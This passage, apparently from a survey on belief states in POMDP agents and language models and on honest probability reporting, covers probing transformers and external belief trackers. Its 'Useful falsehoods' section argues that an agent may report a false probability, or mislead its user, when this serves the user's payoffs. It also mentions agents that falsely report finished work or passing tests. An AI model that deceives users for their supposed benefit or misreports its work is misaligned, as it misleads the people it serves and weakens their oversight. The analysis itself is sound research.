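Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, give POMDP agents an action that requests advice from an adviser of unknown quality. The agents treat the adviser's reliability as part of the hidden state and learn about it from the advice. In a game of chasing a moving target, one agent asked about three times per round when the adviser was good. When the adviser answered at random, the agent soon stopped asking and averaged 0.33 questions per round.

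In a second game, where each question reduced the score by 1, the agents that had to learn the adviser's quality never asked, even when the adviser was nearly perfect. An agent that assumed the adviser was good asked about 2.7 times and scored 11.8 per round with this adviser, compared with 10.2 for an agent that received no advice. The learning agents thought that advice was probably not worth the lost point, and because they never asked, they never found out that it was.

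Language models also find it hard to judge when to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested five models on shopping and household tasks, removing essential details from half of the instructions to leave requests such as "put a mug somewhere". The models could ask for clarification at any point, and received the full instruction if something was missing. Matsnev used three prompts, all of which required the model to state its confidence in each action. The second also kept those statements in the model's history. The third added a rating of how incomplete the request was, and told the model to ask whenever the rating reached 0.5. The table averages the results over the five models. The clarification score (F1) combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete tasks on which the model asked.

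| Prompt | Clarification score, shopping | Clarification score, household | Tasks completed, shopping | Tasks completed, household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 0.18 | 0.39 | 10.0% | 41.2% |
| Confidence kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 | 7.9% | 41.1% |
| Confidence and completeness of request | 0.46 | 0.68 | 10.3% | 37.3% |

The third prompt made the models much better at knowing when to ask, but they didn't complete more tasks, even though half the tasks were impossible to understand fully without asking. DeepSeek-v3.2-exp did especially badly on the household tasks, where its success rate fell from 54% to 23% with the third prompt. It asked for clarification on 93% of the incomplete tasks, but also on many complete ones.

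Average success across the study's five sets of tasks, three of which had no details removed, fell from 28.6% with the first prompt to 27.8% with the second and 27.0% with the third. Matsnev attributes this to the models spending their limited reasoning on whether the request was complete instead of on the task. The overall decline is small enough to be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's success rate on a set of realistic website tasks fell from 32% to 19%. These figures don't include any burden on the user, because the study set no penalty for asking. The third prompt also instructs the model to ask whenever a request seems incomplete, whereas an agent that followed the value-based view would ask only if the answer would make a difference.

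### Useful falsehoods

The obvious objection to this view is that it permits lying. In the second row of the first table, the agent could say "50%" instead of "85%", and the human would still walk away. A designer could break such ties by telling the agent to prefer the honest report. But suppose the human is reckless and opens the right-hand door whenever the reported probability is above 80%. Saying "85%" then leads to an average loss of 6.5, while saying "70%" leads to no loss, so an agent that fully shares the human's payoffs should say "70%".

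Emmons and colleagues describe a subtler case. An assistant that schedules jobs on a computer cluster does not know whether its user prefers machines built around graphics processors or ordinary ones. The user is choosing between two ordinary machines. The assistant makes one look like a graphics machine, sees which one the user picks, and uses what it learns to schedule later jobs. If the user picks whichever machine looks better, the assistant's best policy includes this trick, even if it can send the user any message. The trick is no longer needed if the user can tell the assistant what they prefer. The user benefits overall, but chose a machine based on false information that the assistant deliberately supplied.

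The usual reply is that a reputation for honesty is valuable, so an agent that plans far enough ahead will rarely lie. Gmytrasiewicz imagines a friend called Joe, who says it is cold outside because he would enjoy seeing the listener come out in a winter coat. If Joe plays this joke, the listener may never believe him again, and if both of them know this, the listener has some reason to trust him. If the two will never meet again, the listener loses that reason and should check the weather.

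How much protection this gives depends partly on the chance of discovery and the number of later reports. Suppose the lie to the reckless human gains 6.5, but the human will ignore all later reports if they discover it. The agent expects to make N later reports, each worth 6.7 if the human believes it. If the chance of discovery is d, the expected loss from lying is 6.7 × d × N. With a 10% chance of discovery, honesty has the higher expected value only if the agent expects to make at least ten later reports.

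False probabilities are also hard to discover. A tiger on the left is consistent with a report of 70%, and it would take a few dozen reports with known outcomes to show that the true frequency was 85%. A human who walks away may never learn the outcome. Reputation therefore protects the human least when the agent has seen something the human can't check, which is when the human most needs an honest report. The same problem arises with an agent that might falsely report having finished its work.

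The agent may also be wrong about what the human values. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoffs in such a model may not capture everything the human cares about. The reckless human might prefer to take the risk, or might object to being manipulated whatever the outcome. A designer could add a payoff for being told the truth, but then the agent would be honest because of that payoff, and the claim that it needs no separate rule of honesty would no longer hold.

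A better defence of honesty within this view is to choose one policy for all reports instead of deciding each one separately. An agent that always reports its real probability will sometimes lose 6.5 when the listener is reckless. In return, a listener who knows the policy doesn't have to work out what the agent wants or what it expects them to do. They need to know only how good the agent's evidence is and whether it overlaps with their own. This works only if the listener has reason to believe that the agent follows the policy, and if the agent follows it even when it can see that a lie would do more good.

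## Whether trained networks hold belief states

An agent must have probabilities to report them truthfully, to assert its best guess, or to assert only claims above a probability threshold. In a classical POMDP agent, a programmer writes the belief update into the code, so anyone can print out the belief state b and compare it with a report. Developers train a language model, which is a neural network, to predict the next token of a text (a word or a piece of one), and often train it further on reward, without writing in a belief update. Whether the result has anything like a belief state depends partly on what researchers find inside it and partly on what counts as a belief.

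### Why prediction calls for beliefs

Most of the experiments use hidden Markov models, which are like POMDPs in which the agent only watches. A process moves at random among hidden states and emits a token at each step. The observer sees the tokens but not the states. Let T(x)ᵢⱼ be the probability that the process, when in state i, emits token x and moves to state j. An observer with belief b who sees x should then move to

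b′ⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ T(x)ᵢⱼ ÷ Pr(x | b),

which is the earlier update formula without the action.

Suppose a process has three hidden states, each with its own token, A, B or C. At each step the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. It then emits its new state's token with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. An observer who starts with no information and sees A has the belief (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). A second A changes the belief to about (0.73, 0.13, 0.13), while a B changes it to about (0.32, 0.51, 0.17). Unlike growls in the tiger problem, an A and a B don't cancel, because the state may have changed between them. The past affects the chances of the next token only through this belief.

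A predictor that keeps only the probabilities for the next token can lose the part of the belief it needs to predict later tokens. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random 0 or 1, and repeats. An observer who joins at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random digit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after 10, but the digit after next is certain to be 0 after 01 and is 0 only a quarter of the time after 10. A predictor that discarded this difference would predict the next digit just as well but the one after it less well.

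For a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and carries forward only its internal state, this argument amounts to a theorem. To predict each next token as well as possible, the state must retain all the information from earlier tokens that helps predict any later one. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can access every earlier token at each prediction, so it could recompute what it needs each time. Shai and colleagues therefore treat belief states in transformers as a hypothesis to test.

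### A fractal in a small transformer

Their 2024 experiment, the first of its kind on transformers, used a three-state process called Mess3, which works like the one with the letters A, B and C. They first calculated the exact belief after each possible sequence of letters. A belief over three states can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new letter maps the triangle into a smaller region of itself, and because the same three maps apply repeatedly, the points form a fractal.

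They then trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without telling it anything about the states. For every sequence, they recorded the network's last-layer activations, a list a of 64 numbers. They used linear regression across the sequences to find the weights W and constants c that best fit b ≈ Wa + c. A simple model like this, trained to estimate a variable from a network's activations, is called a probe. The probe's estimates formed the fractal when plotted.

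A regression on 64 numbers might produce a pattern by chance, but three results are evidence against that here. The fractal emerged gradually during training. A probe fitted to 20% of the sequences also worked on the other 80%. Shuffling the beliefs, so that each sequence had the wrong one, made the estimates collapse to the centre of the triangle.

In Mess3, the next-letter probabilities determine the belief, so the network might have represented only those probabilities. A second process makes it possible to test for this. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ, and an observer can reach 36 distinct beliefs, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit. No single layer of the trained transformer represented these beliefs well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the exact beliefs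 closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and distances between next-bit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31), so the network had kept distinctions that made no difference to the next bit. A transformer can predict this process perfectly without keeping those distinctions in a form that a linear probe can read, since someone has built one by hand that does.

### How transformers compute and store beliefs

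Bayes' rule turns one belief into the next, but a transformer's attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, handles those tokens in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention does instead. It starts from the prior and adds a separate correction for each past token, as if that token were the only one:

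estimate = Pr(S) + Σ [ Pr(S | token) − Pr(S) ].

In the example above, which uses the settings of one of their experiments, this rule gives A's state a probability of 0.75 after two As, close to the exact 0.73. After a long run of As it gives 0.93, while the exact belief levels off at 0.82, because the rule gives each A full weight regardless of how much the earlier As have already established. The estimates after attention form a different fractal from the exact beliefs, and later processing in the same layer transforms it into the correct one. Anyone reading off the network's belief therefore needs to know which stage of the layer represents it.

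A network that tracks several processes at once could hold one belief over every combination of their states, or a separate belief about each process. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on five three-dimensional processes running in parallel and combined into a single stream of tokens. The combined belief needs 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs need 10. The networks used about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for all 242. When the processes depended on one another in ways that separate beliefs can't capture, the networks still began with separate beliefs, which lost some accuracy, and added dimensions only later in training.

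This affects what an agent can honestly report. In the earlier example, two tests that pass or fail together each had a 0.9 probability of passing, so the agent's belief that both would pass was also 0.9. A network that stored only the two separate probabilities would not represent that the tests pass or fail together, so it would have no correct joint belief to report.

In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the result to interacting agents. They trained a transformer to predict two simple agents, each responding to the other's outputs, and found that it represented its beliefs about each agent separately, with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the part of the activations that represented one agent's state with the corresponding part from a different history. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those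 implied by the substituted belief, although the substitution worked less well for some other processes.

Hiding part of the interaction can also make beliefs more complicated. In one experiment, an observer who saw both agents' actions needed 8 numbers to track them, but an observer who saw only one agent's actions needed about 22. Transformers trained on the partial record used 27 dimensions on average, compared with 16 for those trained on the full record.

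### Networks trained on reward

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of each action in POMDPs such as mazes. During training, the networks' internal states came to carry more information about the exact beliefs over variables that mattered for reward, and less about irrelevant variables. Networks that carried more information about the relevant beliefs earned more reward. A user may well ask about something that never affected an agent's reward, and the agent may then have no belief for its answer to match.

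Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, stress that computing explicit beliefs is only one way to estimate reward from incomplete observations, and that others scale better. A simple example of another way is the agent in the tiger problem that tracks only how many more growls it has heard from one door than the other.

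### Larger models and ordinary text

These networks all learned from the process they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead tested six existing open language models with up to about 9 billion parameters. They gave each model 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly designed. The models received no further training and no description of the process. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Over the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the exact beliefs with a peak R² of 0.83 to 0.99, depending on the model and process.

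Some of that fit is easy to get. When Balcells and colleagues gave the models sequences of independent letters, probes could still recover much of what the original process would imply about the last few letters. The better evidence is that real sequences usually gave a closer fit, and that for two of the four families of process, the activations held more information about the beliefs than next-letter probabilities could explain.

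They also edited the activations at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. The model's predictions changed to match the new belief, whereas inserting a random belief had no such effect. But a belief contains the next-letter probabilities, so the edit may have worked only by changing those probabilities. It is still unknown whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions.

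The evidence is weaker for natural-looking text. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write 400,000 short documents while pushing its activations in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a model with 110 million parameters on the documents. A probe predicted the exact belief about the active direction with an R² of 0.49, and its top prediction was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer. A control model reached an R² of 0.41 after training on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven. Most of the fit therefore came from recognising the current direction, and only a little from learning how it moves.

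In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) studied a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, on ordinary text, where nobody knows the hidden states. Levinson looked for groups of features whose activity filled a triangle or a pyramid, as beliefs over three or four states would, and found 13 candidates. Features that each cover a different region can also fill a triangle without representing any mixture of states, so Levinson tested whether position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Five of the 13 candidates passed, and three randomly assembled groups failed.

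Levinson also tested whether pushing the activations towards a corner changed the model's text in the expected way. The test requires corners with recognisable meanings, so Levinson ran it only on the one candidate, out of five, that met the standard for this. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person. The candidate scored 0.42, not far above the 0.36 of one random group, and an evaluator couldn't reliably recognise the second-person corner even in unaltered text. Levinson presents the result as preliminary.

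### Criteria for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating a representation inside a language model as a belief. A representation can meet each criterion to varying degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Decoded beliefs are mostly true, or do well on a proper scoring rule, where the model should know the answer | Other properties, such as "most Westerners believe this", coincide with truth on the test questions |
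| Coherence | Decoded probabilities obey the laws of probability, cover combinations of claims, and survive rewording | Many properties besides truth behave this way |
| Uniformity | One method of decoding works across subjects | Models may represent truth differently for different kinds of statement |
| Use | The model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, to produce its output | Output also depends on the model's aims, which may be unknown |

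Their earlier work shows why accuracy isn't enough. Some probes told true sentences from false ones with more than 80% accuracy when the test sentences included no negations. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test also included sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had picked up something other than truth.

The hidden-process experiments do best on accuracy, and they test it in a form that suits partial observability. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that beliefs be reasonable, but chose to require true beliefs because reasonableness is harder to test. Reasonableness is easy to test in these experiments because the researchers know what an ideal observer would believe. A network that has seen misleading letters should have a false belief, and the probe can show that it does.

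The experiments provide less evidence of coherence than they seem to. An ordinary linear probe fitted to probabilities that add up to 1 will give estimates that add up to 1 whatever the activations are, so this result is not evidence about the network. The experiments also have no sentences to negate or reword, so they can't test whether the estimates stay consistent under those changes. They do track how beliefs change as evidence arrives, which Herrmann and Levinstein leave for later work.

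These experiments hardly test uniformity. An agent that answers questions about tigers, tests and file names would need some common way of representing how probable a claim is. Balcells and colleagues fitted a new probe for each sequence. The probes usually carried over to other sequences from the same process, but each process has its own hidden states.

The editing experiments provide evidence that networks use the edited representations, but they measure only the effect on prediction. A belief should also affect what an agent does and what it concludes when it learns something else.

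A more basic problem with applying these results to honesty is that the hidden state in them is whatever generates the next token, which may not be what a user asks about. Suppose a model learns from thousands of work summaries that say "all tests pass" whether or not anyone ran the tests. To predict the next summary, it needs a belief about how people write summaries but not about the tests. If the summaries depended on the test results, a belief about those results would also help the model predict them.

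### Doubts about measured beliefs

Some sceptics argue that a language model can't have beliefs because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans track the truth about many things because doing so helps them reproduce.

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible that language models have degrees of belief but find the evidence inconclusive. They also doubt that the usual ways of measuring degrees of belief would give the right answer even if models have them. Researchers ask the model how confident it is, count how often it gives the same answer, or read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". Developers can train a model to make the resulting number well calibrated, but that doesn't show that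 the number measures a belief. For example, an agent that is 85% confident that the answer is "left" and always states its best guess will say "left" every time, so counting its answers would put its confidence at 100%.

Probes don't rely on the model's answers, but they face a similar objection, since a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A network may also have a good representation and fail to keep using it. Ehrlich and colleagues cite 2026 work by Devin Pereira and Willem Zuidema on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which models encoded the puzzle's state faithfully but lost track of it as they reasoned. Putting the earlier representation back partly restored their performance. It is hard to say what such a model believes partway through its reasoning.

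### Beliefs inferred from choices

Some philosophers would judge whether a system has beliefs by its behaviour, not its internal workings. According to interpretationism, which *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) traces to Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well on the assumption that it is rational. Dispositionalists similarly identify beliefs with tendencies to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies both views to simulated characters run by language models. One character started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, and without that goal it is hard to connect its many conversations during the day or explain how the party came about.

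Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage developed a decision-theoretic version, which derives an agent's probabilities from its choices. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem can open the right-hand door or walk away with nothing. Opening the door is worth 10 if the tiger is on the left, and an experimenter varies the loss L for meeting the tiger. The agent should open the door as long as its probability that the tiger is on the left is above L ÷ (10 + L). If it stops opening the door when L reaches about 57, its probability is 0.85, regardless of how it works internally. On this account, an agent that stores only the difference between the number of growls from the left and from the right believes the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97 after two growls from the left.

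The calculation assumes that the experimenter knows what the agent wants. If the agent minds losses twice as much as the experimenter thinks, it will stop at about 28, and the experimenter will infer a probability of 0.74. With enough choices, the experimenter can work out both beliefs and desires, but only if the choices are consistent.

Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people's beliefs can be inferred from their behaviour, but they chose to look inside language models for practical reasons. In 2024 they saw no clear preferences in these models and little behaviour beyond producing text, and they noted that nobody can pay a model for good forecasts. Those reasons are weaker now. Language models work as agents that choose among actions, and Damani and colleagues trained with a Brier penalty, which rewards good forecasts without money. Researchers still have access to a model's activations,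 an advantage they don't have with people.

The choice between the accounts affects what honesty can mean. If belief is whatever best explains an agent's behaviour, including its reports, then a false report can count as a lie, a mistaken belief or evidence of an unusual desire. To tell these apart, researchers need to see the agent make choices other than reports. An agent that says the danger is on the left and then opens the left-hand door is probably lying, but a chatbot that only answers questions makes few such choices. Researchers could still compare its reports with an internal representation, if they found one and had good reason to call it a belief.

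### What would settle the matter for a large model

A convincing study would combine what the existing experiments do separately. A software agent would work on many programs without being able to run their tests. The experimenter would control how often each kind of program fails and give the agent hints of known reliability, which together determine the correct probability that the tests would pass. A probe fitted on some kinds of program should recover that probability on others. It should also give the complementary probability for "the tests would fail" and do better than a probe fitted to a model trained on the same words without the connection between hints and results.

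The experimenter would then change the represented probability without changing anything the agent can read. If a failure would lose the agent ten times what a success would gain, the agent should submit the program only when the probability of passing is above 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. Raising the represented probability from 0.85 to 0.97 should therefore make the agent submit the program if the representation is a belief. The agent should still not submit it if a failure would lose a hundred times what a success would gain. An edit that only made the word "pass" more likely would not produce this pattern.

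Finally, the probabilities implied by the agent's choices should agree with those the probe recovers. If they do, the agent has the same belief on both accounts, and its report can be compared with that belief. If the probe recovers the correct probability but the choices don't depend on it, the agent has information that it doesn't treat as a belief. If the choices fit a probability that no probe can recover, the agent has a belief only on the behavioural account. Anyone checking the agent's honesty would then have to infer its beliefs from its choices, and could not check a report about something that made no difference to those choices.

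## Beliefs built on an incomplete model or limited computation

An agent can report its belief state exactly and still tell its listener nothing useful. Bayes' rule gives the right probabilities only if the agent's list of possible states includes the true one, the agent can finish the calculation, and it keeps the result. For the report to be useful, those states must also cover what the listener is asking about. Real agents often fail to meet all four conditions, and each failure creates a different problem for honest reporting.

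### When the truth is not on the list

Suppose the agent in the tiger problem listens through a broken microphone that always signals "left", wherever the tiger is. The agent's model has only two states, tiger on the left and tiger on the right, and it assumes that the microphone is 85% accurate. Each "left" therefore multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.67. After five signals the odds are about 5,843 to 1, so the agent gives a 99.98% probability that the tiger is on the left. Because the signals carry no information, the real probability is still 50%. The agent calculates an expected value of almost 10 for opening the right-hand door, but the true expected value is −45.

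The agent's report of 99.98% is honest, because it is exactly what the agent believes, but it is worthless. More listening makes things worse, because the agent started by giving a broken microphone zero probability. Bayes' rule multiplies old probabilities, so that probability stays at zero whatever the agent hears.

The table shows what changes if the agent starts with a 5% probability that the microphone is stuck on "left".

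| "Left" signals in a row | Belief in "left", no doubt about the microphone | Belief in "left", with 5% doubt | Probability that the microphone is stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 81.7% | 9.5% |
| 3 | 99.5% | 92.3% | 14.6% |
| 5 | 99.98% | 90.4% | 19.2% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 82.6% | 34.8% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | 63.5% | 73.1% |

The doubting agent's confidence peaks after three signals and then falls, because a working microphone would probably have produced a "right" by then. This fall depends on the kind of fault the agent suspects. If the agent instead assigns the 5% probability to a microphone that produces random noise, five "lefts" are strong evidence against that fault, and its belief in "left" is still 99.6%.

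*Embedded Agency* (2019) defines "realizability" as the assumption that the agent initially assigns the true environment at least some probability. The assumption matters even for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. Without it, AIXI's prediction errors are still bounded, but the existing proofs that it acts well no longer apply.

Biologists have met this problem when using Bayesian methods to infer evolutionary trees from DNA. According to *Long-Branch Attraction Bias and Inconsistency in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, the probabilities these methods produce match the share of correct inferences when the prior matches the conditions that generated the data. With other priors the two can differ, and some studies found that the probabilities were biased towards particular wrong trees. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics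 and evolution* describes an analysis in which, with enough data, the method assigned increasing probability to an incorrect result. This happened when the candidate trees were almost equally right or wrong, so confidence grew faster than accuracy.

### Disclosing doubt about the model

The agent with two states didn't mention the microphone because it had no doubt about it. Like the football referee who distrusts good linesmen, it reported sincerely from a bad model. Honesty can't require an agent to express a doubt it doesn't have, though a designer can be blamed for leaving that doubt out of the model.

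After five signals, the agent with 5% doubt reports 90.4%. This figure already allows for a stuck microphone, so it is enough for someone who must choose a door immediately, but not for someone who will keep listening. If that listener adopts 90.4%, trusts the microphone and hears a sixth "left", the listener moves up to 98.2%, while the agent, hearing the same signal, moves down to 89.1%. To prevent this, the agent has to add that there is a 19% chance that the microphone is stuck. A report of the full belief state would include that figure, because the microphone's condition is part of the hidden state, but a report that covers only the tiger would omit it without misstating anything.

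An agent may also know that it is relying on the microphone without having a probability that the microphone works. It can then report "99.98% if the microphone works". This is honest, and the listener learns what to check. But the agent can only give this conditional report if it represents the assumption in some way, and the agent with two states does not.

### Uncertainty about what follows from the evidence

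A theorem is true in every possible state of the world, so any probability distribution over states gives it probability 1. An ideal Bayesian agent is therefore certain of every theorem, however long its shortest proof, and of the result of any calculation whose inputs it knows. Suppose a software agent has read a whole program and all its tests, and the tests are deterministic. The results follow from what it has read, so the correct belief state assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the tests passing. The agent may still not know which, because it has neither run the tests nor worked through the code.

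Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows. An agent reduces it by computing rather than by observing more of the world. The standard formalism doesn't allow for an agent that reports 85% confidence in such a consequence, although that may be the most honest report it can give.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about the outputs of long computations, and revises these probabilities the longer it runs. A shorter paper, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), explains the idea using a stock market. Each statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The agent's probability for the statement on a given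 day is the price at which it will buy or sell that share. Roughly, the agent is a logical inductor if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

This condition forces the prices to reflect patterns. Suppose the agent prices "this program passes its tests" at 50 cents for one program after another, and nine in ten eventually turn out to pass. A trader who buys a share each time gains 40 cents on average and can keep doing so forever. A logical inductor must therefore raise its price towards 90 cents, even though it can't yet work out the result for any new program. If an easily computed feature of the programs separated the passes from the failures, the inductor would have to learn that too. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that their algorithm develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, which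 an agent needs to report them.

The guarantee concerns the long run. The condition rules out only unlimited profits, so the prices can be badly wrong on any particular day, and a user who asks one question about one program has no assurance that the answer is accurate. Logical induction still provides a coherent account of what an honest "85%" could mean when the evidence already settles the matter.

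Limited computation also means that an agent's history no longer determines its belief. Two agents that have read the same code can honestly report 50% and 95% if one has thought about it for longer. An evaluator who compared these reports with the ideal belief state, which is 0 or 1, would find both wrong and learn nothing about whether either was honest. "I haven't worked it out" is more useful to a listener than "50%" alone, because it implies that somebody could settle the question by running the tests.

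### Questions about something the model lacks

A belief state b answers a question about a variable Y through the sum

Pr(Y = y) = Σₛ Pr(Y = y | s) b(s).

If the agent's model doesn't connect Y to its states, the term Pr(Y = y | s) is missing and the belief state implies no answer. This is an ontology mismatch, in which the questioner divides up the world differently from the agent. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty for best guesses avoids the problem by assuming that the agent's model has the same variables as the world.

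*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) gives the example of an investment agent whose model has a single state, "Inflation Shock", for both inflation with strong growth and inflation with weak growth (stagflation). Suppose the agent gives that state a probability of 0.8 and a client asks how likely stagflation is. Any number from 0 to 0.8 is consistent with the agent's belief. If the agent answers 0.8 because "Inflation Shock" is its closest match, it reports its belief about both kinds of inflation together. If it answers 0.4, it makes up a split between them that isn't in its model. It can honestly say "at most 0.8" only if it knows that stagflation falls entirely within "Inflation Shock".

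The labels on an agent's states can mislead in the same way. Dixon's own test system tracked several economic regimes and kept giving a high probability to the one called "Crisis" while markets did fairly well. Dixon explains that this state may have absorbed several kinds of uncertainty, such as geopolitical shocks and interest-rate volatility, that had no state of their own. A client who read "Crisis" in its ordinary sense would have misunderstood an accurate report of the agent's belief. Dixon points out that better calibration can't repair a poor choice of states, because all the agent's later calculations depend on that choice.

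Ordinary testing may not reveal a mismatch. Suppose the two states in an agent's model are "the money is behind the right-hand door" and "the money is behind the left-hand door", and it has learned to answer "Where is the tiger?" by naming the door without the money. In the normal game this translation is always correct. If someone replaces the money with a second tiger, neither state fits. The agent's earlier answers would not have shown whether it was tracking the tiger or the money. Anyone training a system to answer honestly has to deal with this ambiguity, and rewarding correct answers in normal games doesn't remove it.

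### What the agent has thrown away

An agent can often act well on much less than its full belief state. If two beliefs give every plan the same value, the agent can treat them as one and lose no reward. With one action left in the tiger problem, it needs to remember only whether its probability that the tiger is behind the left door is below 0.1, above 0.9 or in between. If someone then asked for the probability, the agent could report that it was above 0.9 but not that it was 0.97.

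Other questions may have no stored answer. Suppose each growl also indicates whether the tiger is male or female, which doesn't affect the rewards. An agent that has learned to keep only what affects reward will drop this information, as the recurrent networks of Lambrechts and colleagues tended to do with irrelevant variables. If a user later asks about the tiger's sex, the agent can honestly say that it doesn't know. It would be false to say that it never had any evidence, but the agent may have no record of that evidence.

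Compression that loses nothing useful under one model can also discard information that another model needs. If an agent knows that its microphone is 85% accurate, it can safely store only how many more times it has heard "left" than "right". Suppose it then learns that 5% of microphones are stuck on "left". A lead of five could have come from five "lefts", in which case the probability should fall to 90.4%. It could also have come from six "lefts" and one "right", in which case the probability should stay at 99.98%, since a stuck microphone never signals "right". An agent that stored only the lead can't tell which figure to report, but it could have if it had kept the full history.

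Agents built on language models have a cruder version of this problem, because many of them save notes that state one conclusion and no uncertainty. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service and records that the service has failed, when the real cause might be a temporary limit on requests. The agent then avoids the service, so it never makes the observation that would correct the note. If a user asks about the service a week later, the agent will sincerely report a failure, without hedging.

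### Keeping the belief outside the network

Several groups have responded by storing the agent's belief outside the network as explicit numbers or text, partly because language models are unreliable at updating beliefs themselves. Ilanyan and Jain, in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, had Llama-3.1-70B play two-handed poker and state its beliefs about the opponent's cards. Its 1,084 stated beliefs were slightly closer to the probabilities implied by the cards alone than to those that also accounted for the opponent's actions.

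*Belief-State Engine* uses a conventional program to apply Bayes' rule to a given POMDP, then gives the language model the resulting probabilities but not the history. With GPT-4o, this system opened the safe door in 95% of 40 rounds of the tiger problem. Two other versions, one that saw only the latest signal and one that kept a written summary of its beliefs, each succeeded in 80% of rounds and always opened a door immediately. The difference is six rounds, and the first system succeeded in only 84% of a separate run of 25 rounds with the same settings. On a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the three systems' scores were too close to distinguish. The abstract describes comparisons with six alternatives, but the experiments cover only these two.

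This system would do nothing about the broken microphone. It alerts its operator only when an observation has zero probability under the model, and a run of "lefts" never has zero probability. Even twenty identical signals in a row would occur about 4% of the time with a working microphone. A designer could add the microphone's condition to the list of states, but each yes-or-no fact added this way doubles the list. The number of steps in the basic method grows with the square of the number of states, so tracking 20 such facts would require about a trillion steps per update.

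Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, let a language model choose when to query a belief tracker. In a text game about household tasks, the model can look up an object and receive a ranked list of places it might be. They found that this access improved performance. The tracker starts with equal probabilities for all the places an object could be, and rules out each one that the agent finds empty. If a mug could be in any of ten cupboards and nine are empty, the tracker assigns a probability of 1 to the tenth. That is correct in the game, but in a real house somebody may have moved the mug to a place the tracker doesn't include.

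The memory system of Liao and colleagues doesn't need a complete list. A language model proposes possible conclusions as evidence arrives, and the system keeps rival conclusions with a score for each. New evidence of strength Δ changes a score p to

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

up to a maximum of 0.99. In the same household game, agents with this memory completed 59% of tasks, compared with 54% for the best rival memory system and 22% for agents with no memory. In tests on long conversations, the true conclusion ended up with the highest score about 88% of the time.

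These scores are useful for ranking, but Liao and colleagues say they are not calibrated, so an agent shouldn't report them as probabilities. The scores of rival conclusions can add up to more than 1. If each "left" from the microphone had a strength of 0.7, the score would reach the maximum of 0.99 after four signals. A single "right" would then reduce it to 0.25, because the system assigns that fixed score to any conclusion that new evidence contradicts. Under Bayes' rule, the probability would fall only from 99.9% to 99.5%. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues built a similar tracker for simulated debates. It instead adjusts the log-odds of a single proposition, with a setting for how strongly the agent responds to evidence.

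Other systems have the language model write the whole belief in words. In *ABBEL* (Lidayan, Bjorner et al., 2025), models replaced their history with a written belief after every step and chose each action from that text alone. This reduced success in some games, by up to 58% for DeepSeek R1 and 17% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The written beliefs omitted information, contained wrong conclusions (for example, that a secret code couldn't contain a repeated digit) and sometimes included false memories of earlier turns. In a game of Twenty Questions where the answer was "waistcoat", R1's belief after 15 questions described a strapless bridal garment and marked this as confirmed. Without the history, the model could not go back and find the mistake.

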